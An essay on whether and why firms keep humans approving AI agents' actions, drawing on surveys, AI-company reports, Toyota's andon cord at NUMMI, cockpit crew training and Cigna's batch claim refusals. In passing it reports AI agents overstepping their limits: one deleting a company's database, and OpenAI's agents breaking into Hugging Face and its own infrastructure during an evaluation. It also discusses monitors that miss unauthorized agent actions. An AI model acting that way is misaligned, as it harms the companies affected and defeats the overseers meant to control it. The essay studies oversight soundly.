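The sudden fall in VentureBeat's figure is weaker evidence of a real change than it looks, because the July and August surveys reached different, self-selected people. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but this does not explain the fall, because the figure for that group alone dropped from 88% to 61%. The two groups probably differed in other ways as well. The share using OpenAI's own tool for testing AI systems jumped from 31% to 59% between the surveys, and it is unlikely that so many firms adopted one tool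 in a month.

Most of the organizations behind these surveys also have a commercial interest in the results. EY and Genpact advise companies on AI. Pogorelec's article does not say who paid for the Vanson Bourne survey, but it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy. Consultants benefit from the message that firms have given AI a lot of power and now need help controlling it. In September EY (2026) announced that firms were adopting autonomous AI faster than they could oversee it, and in December it reported that only 6% had the full set of controls it recommends. Stack Overflow runs a website where programmers answer one another's questions, so it benefits if people still value human expertise. These interests affect which questions a survey includes and which answers reach the headline, though they do not make the figures false.

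The surveys are therefore consistent with most firms letting some software act alone but few letting agents take consequential actions without human oversight.

### AI companies as employers

AI companies know their agents better than any customer does, and their researchers already use far more AI than they could check step by step. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reading through that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it.

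The agents still needed help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. By October, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, and may have become better at choosing ones that suited the agents. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run AI models.

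These figures measure what agents can do, not what OpenAI permits, because a researcher who helps a stuck agent isn't approving its actions. OpenAI reserves some decisions for people, who set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A firm that wanted to protect its managers' authority would reserve the same decisions. But OpenAI's researchers also complained that agents had poor judgment about research, which is reason enough not to let agents direct it.

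Google also combines heavy use of AI with human approval. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In October the news site Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI can write most of the code while people are involved in most of the changes, because an engineer may ask for a change, correct the AI's first attempt and then approve the second.

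At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The figure partly depends on Claude's own ratings. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer approved only this last step, which would affect other people's work.

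Even this kind of review can slow software releases. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software firms released. Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck. Firms that keep human review may be giving up output, as General Electric may have done at Lynn, although some of the unreleased code may not have been worth releasing.

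### The reasons firms give

The people who limit agents mostly say they worry about mistakes and security. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of Stack Overflow's respondents were concerned about accuracy and 77% about security and privacy. In the EY survey, 55% of leaders named reliability or judgment as one of their three biggest barriers to using agents.

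Law and liability seem to matter less, at least to engineers. Pan and colleagues found that 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But the question was about the hardest part of developing an agent, so an engineer could name reliability even if the legal department requires a signature on every contract.

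Preserving managers' authority barely appears among the stated reasons for limiting agents, partly because surveys rarely offer it as an answer. Stack Overflow's list of possible barriers covered cost, company IT policy, security, accuracy and the effort of integrating agents with other systems. It did not include fear of losing influence, which managers might not have selected anyway. The closest result is from the Vanson Bourne survey, where 37% said AI had caused confusion about who owned a decision. That shows decision rights are in question, but not that managers limit agents to keep those rights.

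A stronger hint comes from the AI Pulse Survey by EY, in which 89% of senior leaders agreed that built-in human intervention "will always be crucial". Leaders who wanted a person involved only until agents became reliable would have no reason to agree with "always". But EY chose the wording, and some leaders may have agreed because they expect AI will always make some serious mistakes. Many of the same leaders also expected agents to manage business units, which an EY executive said seemed to contradict their other answer.

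### Does review follow risk?

Firms' behavior is better evidence of why they review AI agents' actions than the reasons they give. If the purpose is safety, their reviews should focus on the actions that could do the most harm.

The firms in VentureBeat's survey that had dropped human review had done so only for low-risk agents or changes. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there would matter less. Some let an agent read a system but not change it. In one arrangement, a second AI model scored each answer, and staff checked the doubtful answers and a random sample of the rest. Staff could then focus on likely errors and still estimate how many the scoring missed.

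Anthropic's data are less clear. Claude scored each type of action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to act. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Few types of action scored high on both, but most actions carried little risk, so the combination would have been rare even if nobody had supervised riskier actions more closely.

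The same data include a result that a safety motive does not easily explain. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Complexity is not the same as risk, but a complex task gives an agent more opportunities to do something its user did not foresee. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving every step takes too long when there are hundreds of steps. People seem to supervise agents where it is easy, which may not be where it is most useful. A desire to guard their authority does not easily explain the result either, since people with that motive would presumably care most about the larger tasks.

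### Does review relax as agents improve?

A firm that reviews agents' work for safety should also need less review as agents make fewer mistakes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some of that fall probably happened without anyone deciding to supervise less, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives people fewer reasons to intervene.

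Outside the AI companies, worries about agents have eased and use has grown. In a year, the share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who said the same of security fell from 56% to 44%. The share who used agents at work rose from 31% to 59%. These changes are consistent with organizations keeping humans in the loop for safety, but the survey has no earlier figure for how many people let agents work alone.

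The rise in VentureBeat readers who expected to keep human review, if it is real, points the other way, but it need not reflect a wish for authority. Among firms that tested their AI before release, 61% said that in the previous year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. A firm that learns its tests miss serious faults has good reason to keep a person in charge, even while agents improve.

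In EY's survey, 6% of organizations had what EY considers full controls, meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Of these, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%.

If managers wanted approval mainly as a safeguard, they should be more willing to drop it once they had another safeguard, and these figures fit that. But monitoring also lets managers see the work, which is part of controlling it, so they could give up approval and keep most of their control. The group is also small, at around 105 organizations, and firms that trusted agents more may have invested more in monitoring them.

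### A deleted database and a break-in

The changes a firm makes after a serious failure provide another test. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. An approval step might have prevented this, but a firm could guard against the same loss without requiring approval for every action.

If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each review costs $4, the invented figure from the supplier payments example, reviewing them all costs $4,000. If only 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, reviewing just those eight costs $32, but the firm has to know which eight they are. Deleting a database can be reversed only if a separate copy survives, so a firm may do better to protect its copies than to ask a manager to judge each command. If a firm responded to a deletion by sending every minor edit to a senior manager, that would suggest panic or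 a wish for control more than a careful response to the risk.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It responded by shutting down the service it used for training and restoring it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also extended its monitoring and began to require stronger evidence that models were behaving as intended throughout training.

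On August 7, early evidence suggested that the model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI further restricted work on it. The computing power allocated to models in Astra's class fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI's response matched the risk fairly closely. It put the tightest limits on the model that seemed most dangerous, and it changed what agents could reach instead of asking managers to approve more of their actions. That makes sense, because an approval step catches only the actions an agent submits and does little about an agent that gets outside its limits. However, this account comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to emphasize its caution after such an embarrassment. Researchers could also use most of the computing power elsewhere, so the August restrictions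 probably hindered their work less than one might assume from the 59.2% figure.

### Putting human control first

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. According to THE Journal, an education technology magazine, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

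A company that would rather have a task fail than lose control seems to be making the choice that Noble attributed to General Electric, although Noble was writing about managers' control over workers and the draft concerns people's control over an AI system. A rule that a model must accept shutdown could help an engineer who has noticed a dangerous fault or, equally, a department head who dislikes being bypassed. Which of them it helps depends on who may order a shutdown and for what reasons.

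Ranking control first can also be a safety measure. Nobody can predict every way a powerful model might go wrong, and being able to stop it can prevent harm that nobody foresaw.

OpenAI believes the decision to pursue rapid self-improvement by AI must depend on whether the company can keep people in control and whether the public has made "informed democratic choices" about what could be gained and lost. The second condition is about who should govern the technology, and having OpenAI staff approve an AI's actions would do little to satisfy it.

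### Will competition remove the human?

Competition may force firms to change how much human approval they require, whatever they prefer today. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over the economy and government without a sudden takeover by AI. On its account, as AI becomes better and cheaper than human labour, organizations that keep people involved in decisions fall behind those that do not. Each organization therefore has good reason to remove people from more of its decisions, even if people as a whole would prefer to keep their influence.

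The invented figures for supplier payments illustrate how the pressure would work. If the agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong, reviewing a payment costs $4 but brings only $1.20 in averted harm and legal value. A firm that reviews a million payments a year therefore loses $2.8 million on review, and a rival without review can charge lower prices. A manager's enjoyment of authority doesn't help the firm match those prices. If the agent gets 5% of payments wrong, the same $4 review brings $11, and the rival loses money by skipping it.

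In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that firms will keep paying for control because AI without enough of it will make too many mistakes to be good business. They also argue that a growing share of people's work will consist of controlling AI, though they do not expect people to approve every action. In their view, companies could remove most approval clicks and still keep people in charge through monitoring, audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

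The two arguments are closer than they seem on the approval click. They differ on whether people will still have real influence once it is gone, and on how much the AI's mistakes will hurt the firm that uses it. The Vanson Bourne survey has some evidence for each side. In it, 87% of respondents said their company needed to authorize AI projects faster to stay competitive. But 45% placed strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

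Competition can also take a long time to hurt firms that prefer control. Ten years after Ctrip showed that working from home could save money, no major Chinese firm offered hybrid working, and those firms were still in business. Firms with few rivals or comfortable profits could keep unnecessary approval steps for just as long.

Competition is also a poor way to separate useful review from useless review when the harm falls on someone else. A retailer whose agent pays too many refunds loses its own money, so it will want someone to notice. A lender whose agent wrongly rejects good applicants may lose only a little profit on each, while the applicants lose the chance to buy a home. If nobody holds the lender responsible, competition could lead it to cut the reviewer who would have caught the mistake.

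## Who may stop the assembly line: General Motors and Toyota

In the supplier payments example, no money moves until a manager approves it. Toyota's assembly lines, by contrast, keep moving until somebody objects, and assembly workers are expected to do so. General Motors (GM) watched this system closely from 1984 in a California factory it owned jointly with Toyota, but had great difficulty repeating it in its own plants.

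### How the andon cord works

At Toyota, a board of lights called the andon hangs above the factory floor, and each work station has a cord within reach. A worker who finds a fault, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls the cord. The board lights up, a tune plays and the team leader comes over. The line halts when the cars reach a fixed point, unless the two have fixed the fault by then and one of them has pulled the cord again. According to a 1987 report quoted in Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026), every employee had authority to stop the line "if a problem cannot be corrected immediately".

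This is slightly less than full authority to stop the line. Shook (2010), whom Toyota hired to help train the joint plant's American staff, writes in *How to Change a Culture* that the line stops only after the team leader decides to let it. But the leader has only about a minute to decide, and according to the plant's head of manufacturing, the line stopped unless someone pulled the cord a second time. The leader was an hourly worker, not a manager, and earned 40 cents an hour more than the rest of the team.

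At GM, Ford and Chrysler, a worker who saw a fault tried to get the foreman's attention, and the foreman usually let the car go on for somebody to repair later. In 1995 Shook watched a worker at a plant near Detroit fit the wrong part to a car, notice the mistake just after the car had moved on, and do nothing. There was no cord and no team leader nearby. A red button thirty paces away would have shut down the whole line and brought a supervisor, whose response the worker would probably not have welcomed.

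Stopping an assembly line is expensive. In *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler 1992), the main study of the joint plant, the plant's head of manufacturing estimated that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line stood still for about 30 minutes per shift. At one car a minute, the plant lost about 30 cars per shift.

But a fault also becomes more expensive to fix the longer the line runs. Suppose a badly adjusted tool damages every car that passes, and the worker has to wait four minutes for a foreman's permission to stop the line. By then the tool has damaged four more cars, and workers further along may have covered the damage with other parts.

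### NUMMI and its workers

GM closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. Workers there had often gone on strike and sometimes sabotaged the cars. By the time it closed, about a quarter of them were absent on a typical day, and the union had more than 700 unresolved grievances.

The plant reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). GM wanted to make a small car profitably and see Toyota's methods, and Toyota wanted experience with American workers and suppliers. Toyota ran the factory. About 85% of the first 2,200 hourly workers, including the entire union leadership, had worked at the old plant. Some people from GM doubted that these workers should have the cord, and asked, "You intend to give these workers the right to stop the line?" Toyota answered that it meant to give them the obligation to stop it.

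John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT, compared the new plant with the old one, with another GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and with Takaoka, the Toyota factory in Japan on which NUMMI was modelled. Adler reproduces the results, which use 1978 figures for Fremont and 1986 figures for NUMMI:

| | GM Framingham | GM Fremont | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per car | 40.7 | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
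| Hours after adjusting for differences between plants | 30.8 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability score (higher is better) | 2.1–3.0 | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

Without adjustments, NUMMI seems to have used less than half as much labour per car as the old plant. The saving is about a third after adjusting for car size, optional equipment, workers' breaks, the number of welds and how many of the welds robots did. Absence averaged 2.5% over NUMMI's first four years. In 1989 buyers reported 117 problems per 100 NUMMI cars, compared with an industry average of 151.

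Krafcik had worked at NUMMI as a quality engineer and may have been biased in its favor, but GM's own inspections and customer surveys gave similar results on quality. *The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012) describes how MIT's researchers extended his comparison to 70 plants in 16 countries. To measure quality, the researchers counted only defects that an assembly plant can control, such as water leaks and poor paint, and left out those that came from a car's design or its suppliers.

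### What else changed at Fremont

These improvements cannot all be due to the cord, because almost everything else about the plant changed too. NUMMI built a version of the Corolla, which Toyota had designed to be easy to assemble and had already been making in Japan. Toyota also managed suppliers differently. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) cites research finding that parts from Japanese suppliers had about a tenth as many defects as parts from American ones.

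NUMMI's record suggests that suppliers mattered a lot to quality. When the plant replaced one of its models, it brought in several new American suppliers, and some of their parts needed more work. Workers had the cord the whole time, but reported problems still rose from 117 per 100 cars in 1989 to 145 in 1990, slightly worse than the industry average, before returning to 117 a year later.

Fear of losing their jobs again may also have caused the workers to improve. At the end of 1983, 40% of the people who had lost their jobs at Fremont were still out of work, and some NUMMI workers told Adler that managers played on their fear of another closure. The chairman of the union's bargaining committee disagreed that fear was the cause. He said plenty of plants had closed and laid people off without any such improvement, because the managers had gone on as before.

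NUMMI also promised not to lay anyone off unless severe economic conditions threatened the company's survival. In 1988 it was using less than 60% of its capacity, but it kept all its surplus workers and gave them training and other tasks. This job security is a rival explanation for the plant's results, but it may also be part of what makes a cord useful. Pulling the cord can show managers where the work could be organized better, and better organized work needs fewer people. Workers who could be laid off as a result have a reason not to pull it.

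*Point/Counterpoint*, a critique of a later comparison between NUMMI and a Volvo plant, argues that a difference in assembly hours at one point in time cannot show how well a plant learns. The same objection applies to the cord. The best evidence for the cord's importance would be a plant that adopted most of Toyota's system but discouraged people from stopping the line. GM's plant in Van Nuys, California, comes fairly close.

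### Van Nuys

GM had threatened to close its Van Nuys plant. In spring 1986, workers there voted 53% to 47% to accept the "team concept", GM's version of Toyota's system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Team Lost*. Workers would belong to small teams and could stop the line to fix defects. GM installed the system in May 1987 and gave everyone at least seven days of classroom training.

A few months later the plant manager sent out a letter that scolded workers for stopping the line so often. By 1990, when the Los Angeles Times compared the two plants in *State's Two Car Plants* (1990), workers at Van Nuys said that managers discouraged them from stopping the line to fix defects. The plant had the lighted boards and the chimes, but its results were much worse:

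| | Van Nuys | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that passed final inspection without repairs | About 35%, in one month of 1989 | 85%, over 13 months |
| Hours of labour per car | About 32 | About 25 |
| Absent on a typical day | 17% | 6% |
| Robots | 24 | 220 |

The robots account for part of the difference in hours. The inspection figures are more relevant to the cord, but the Van Nuys figure comes from a leaked audit of a single month, and the plant built sports cars with some old design faults. One worker said the brake lines were easily damaged, and the leaks appeared only at the next station, when somebody added the fluid. Stopping the line would have caught each leak, but preventing the leaks would have required a redesign.

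Both managers and workers resisted the new system. Lean Blog's *What GM Failed to Learn from NUMMI* (2015) quotes a radio documentary in which one of the managers GM sent from NUMMI to Van Nuys recalls that many workers saw no need to change. The documentary's reporter thought they had a point, because the system would have eliminated a quarter of the jobs and weakened seniority rights. GM laid off 400 people at Van Nuys in the summer of 1989.

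The plant was due to close in August 1992, but that doesn't prove the failure of the team concept caused the closure. Three-quarters of the cars it built were sold east of Denver, and bringing parts from the Midwest added about $250 to the cost of each car.

### Why GM's managers kept the line moving

One explanation is that GM's managers wanted to keep control. They had always decided when the line stopped, and the cord gave some of that authority to workers they were used to commanding. At Fremont, managers would not even let workers open a box of circuit breakers because they feared sabotage.

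An incident at Van Nuys suggests that at least one supervisor cared more about output than authority. When the night shift ran out of a panel for one side of the car, the supervisor spent twenty minutes trying to hammer the panel for the other side into place. The line had already stopped, and the worker who told the story thought it would have run again if the wrong part had gone in faster. Someone concerned mainly with authority could have declared the stop and sent everyone home, whereas this supervisor would probably have disliked a stop whoever ordered it.

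Managers may also have had little to gain from letting workers stop the line. Suppose that doing so costs a plant $600,000 in lost output in the first year, while people learn to use the cord, and saves $300,000 in repairs each year after that. The plant comes out ahead only after the third year. Van Nuys had three plant managers in three years, so each could expect to leave before the savings exceeded the losses.

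Helper and Henderson offer a more general version of this argument. They think GM first misunderstood Toyota's advantage. One executive ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. Even after GM understood better, it struggled with relational contracts, the economists' term for understandings that nobody can write down completely or enforce in court. People keep to them because they value the future relationship, so workers who expect their plant to close have little reason to. The cord depends on such an understanding, since no rule can list every good reason to stop the line. Workers have to trust that managers won't punish an honest mistake, and managers have to trust that workers aren't pulling the cord for a rest.

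GM's history made this trust harder to build. According to Helper and Henderson, GM treated workers as interchangeable and believed that experts could control their work through careful specifications. This belief is close to the separation of planning from doing that Braverman described. It can keep managers from sharing authority even if they don't enjoy having it, because managers who think workers know nothing useful will expect a cord that stops the line to reduce output for no benefit.

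It is therefore plausible that GM kept the decision with managers to preserve their control, but there is stronger evidence that doing so let faults through. The worker at the station is often the only person who can see a fault while it is still cheap to fix. A firm that makes this worker wait for someone senior will catch fewer faults, whether it does so out of pride, distrust or concern for output.

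### The cord as a means of control

The American labour writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter thought the cord strengthened managers' control. In *Management's "Ideal" Concept* (1989), they call the system "management by stress". In a traditional plant, managers want every light on the board to be green. Under management by stress, a board that stays green means the plant has too many workers or a line that runs too slowly. Managers speed up the line or remove people until some stations start to struggle, fix those stations, and then do it again.

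When a worker pulls the cord, managers can also see who has fallen behind. Parker and Slaughter describe a woman at a Mazda plant in Michigan who pulled it several times in one day. The next day several managers came to watch her and set up a video camera. She stopped pulling the cord, fell so far behind that she stepped off the end of a platform, and hurt her ankle. According to the co-worker who told the story, managers said it was her own fault for not pulling the cord. Parker and Slaughter conclude that the right to stop the line is an illusion.

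A union official at NUMMI complained similarly to Adler that supervisors ran over to restart the line and sometimes didn't stay to find out what was wrong. Adler's later interviews suggest that this was temporary. He interviewed only 16 people and let managers review the material, although they asked for no changes. Even the plant's critics told him they preferred NUMMI to the old Fremont plant.

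Adler largely agrees with Parker and Slaughter about the pace of work. The old plant planned to keep an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds of every minute, and NUMMI planned for about 57. NUMMI's workers had much less freedom than the lathe operators in General Electric's Pilot Program. Teams timed themselves with stopwatches and agreed on the best way to do each job, which everyone then had to follow. One worker refused to report any spare seconds, reasoning as Taylor's machinists had that managers would only fill them with more work.

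The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers to design jobs, and NUMMI had none. But those engineers had had little real authority. A union representative told Adler that in most American car plants an engineer designed a job, the foreman changed it, and the worker ignored them both. NUMMI's managers gave up part of the right to design jobs and to stop the line, and in return learned how people actually did the work and where it went wrong. Managers may therefore have good reason to accept the cord if they want real control over the work, but not if they want to be the ones giving orders.

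Because managers can use the cord to catch errors or to put pressure on workers, the number of pulls is hard to interpret. NUMMI's managers took a falling number as a sign of better quality. Suppose workers find 100 faults a day and pull the cord for 80, and later pulls drop to 40. Workers may now be finding only 50 faults and letting 10 through, or they may still be finding 100 and letting 60 through because they have become afraid to report them. Managers can tell which has happened only with a separate check, such as final inspection. NUMMI's inspectors passed 85% of cars without repairs, so its workers were probably not hiding most of the faults. Laws that let human overseers halt an AI system raise the same problem, because an overseer who never uses the power may have found nothing wrong or may be afraid to use it.

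### Good cars and injured workers

Some defects, such as a rattle or a badly fitted glove box, aren't dangerous. Parker, whose own magazine quotes him beside *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* (Parker, 2015), argues that by "quality" Toyota does not mean a better or safer car for the buyer.

A plant that is good at catching defects in its cars can still harm its workers. A worker can pull a cord more easily for a loose bolt than for a job that will damage their wrists over six months. In *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System*, Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997) examine NUMMI's introduction of a new model in 1993, when the design of the jobs caused workers physical problems. A model introduction two years later went better. They conclude that employee involvement alone did not make managers and workers want the same things, and that managers had more reason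 to improve safety when workers had a strong voice and regulators were also strong.

### Speaking up in the cockpit

Aviation is a better test of whether authority gets in the way of safety, because a captain who ignores a warning may die along with everyone else. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two crew members mentioned that fuel was low but did not insist. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, and ten people died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, called for training captains to manage in a more participative way and other crew members to be more assertive. United started such a course in 1981, and this kind of training became known as crew resource management.

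In 1994 the Safety Board published a review of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to notice or challenge another's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. First officers finding it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct them would explain this imbalance. But captains may also choose to fly when conditions are difficult, which would raise their share of accidents too.

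There is good evidence that the training changes how crews behave. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and worked together better afterwards, at least in simulators. They could not establish that it prevented accidents, which is hard to do because accidents are so rare. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per two million flights. If the training halved that risk, the airline would go from expecting one accident every four years to one every eight, and it would take decades to detect the difference.

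Some pilots dismissed the early courses as charm school. They had as much reason as anyone to want a safe flight, so their resistance is evidence that people can defend their rank even when it endangers them. Junior crew members had the same reason to speak up but often didn't, which suggests a hierarchy can suppress warnings even if nobody at the top wants it to.

Under crew resource management, the captain keeps the final say over most decisions, because a plane in the air cannot stop while the crew discuss a problem. But the crew can usually break off a landing and try again, using some extra fuel and a few minutes. Many airlines therefore let either pilot call off a landing, and whoever is flying has to climb away before asking why.

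## Approvals that check little: insurance claims and AI agents

A person who approves a computer's decisions may not have looked at the case, whereas a car worker who pulls the andon cord has usually seen the fault. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described an extreme example at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

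### How Cigna refused claims

Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), uses a list that shows which illnesses Cigna will pay to have treated or tested for with each procedure. The patient's doctor sends in a bill after the treatment. If the diagnosis on the bill does not match the list, software marks the claim for refusal. The claim then goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

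Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Company documents showed that in two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

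Before PxDx, a nurse screened each doubtful claim and a medical director reviewed it. Refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill. In 2014, before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated that the change would lead it to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing all those claims would have cost almost $3.6 million, so the plan made money only if the doctors did not look closely.

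Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though nobody could have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records, so a longer review does not guarantee a better decision.

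Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. In a letter to the company, a congressional committee pointed to a different group of decisions, Cigna's refusals to authorize treatment in advance. ProPublica reports that about 80% of the refusals appealed in that group were overturned. But patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all PxDx refusals could be much lower.

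### Cigna's reply and its likely motive

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built PxDx to pay routine claims faster, and that the system never stops anyone from getting care because the review happens afterwards. Its lawyers said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before signing, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. They also argued that the coverage policies already reflect published medical research, so a doctor can rely on them and work quickly.

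This last argument has some merit, since comparing a bill with a policy takes moments if the policy is sound and the bill has the right code. But in that case Cigna makes the medical judgment when it writes the list, and the doctor's signature adds little except compliance with the law.

The case is therefore much better evidence of a wish to comply with the law and cut costs than of a wish for authority. Cigna seems to have wanted the legal value of a doctor's signature for as little money as possible. The medical directors gained no real say over the claims they signed. If Cigna had wanted to protect their authority, it would have given them more to decide. Instead, it sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. A former official who helped conceive the system recalled thinking that it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and said that the legal department approved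 it.

### The lawsuit and the new state laws

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the software. Drozd answered that if a health plan promises a decision by a medical director, Cigna cannot let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage a judge must assume the patients' account is true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

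Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that Drozd dismissed the patients' most direct claim, for payment of their bills, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving claims rest on the plans' promise of a doctor's review and on a California law that allows only a qualified health professional to refuse care on medical grounds. Three of the six patients also lost the right to sue over PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their insurance claims, and they had none to the contrary.

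Two named patients remained in the case by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed that month. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court has set the trial for November 30, 2027.

Seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, and six already had them, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). All the new laws prevent an algorithm from making the final decision on a refusal, though Illinois's will not take effect until 2028. Washington allows only a licensed health professional to refuse to authorize treatment on medical grounds, and the reviewer must consider the patient's clinical history. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes Washington's law as perhaps the most comprehensive of the new ones. Arizona requires an independent review before a refusal and forbids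 insurers to rely solely on any other source, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

A rule that a doctor must use independent judgment is hard to enforce, because a doctor who spends one second on a claim can sign the same statement as one who spends ten minutes. Maryland's approach may be more useful. Since June 2026, insurers there have had to report every quarter how many claims and requests they refuse and whether they used AI or other software to do so. The state's insurance commissioner may investigate if refusals rise significantly, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A regulator with these figures could notice a system like PxDx soon after an insurer switched it on. The figures would not show which refusals were wrong, so somebody would still have to reopen a random sample to find out.

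### How often people approve what an agent asks

People who use AI agents can face a similar stream of requests, although nobody sets them a quota. A coding agent may ask to edit a file, run a command and install software within a few minutes. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

That figure does not show whether the users were careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two people each approve 930. One reads every request and refuses 18 of the harmful ones, along with 52 harmless ones out of caution. The other refuses 70 at random and stops only one or two harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 93%, and an outsider could tell them apart only by checking which requests each approved and refused.

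Public measurements of that kind are rare for people who supervise agents, as are figures on how long they spend on each request. Anthropic has published more about the software it offers as a substitute for human approval. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model decides which actions can go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorized, and it missed 17% of them. Without the same test on people, it is unclear whether users approving each action themselves would have missed more or fewer.

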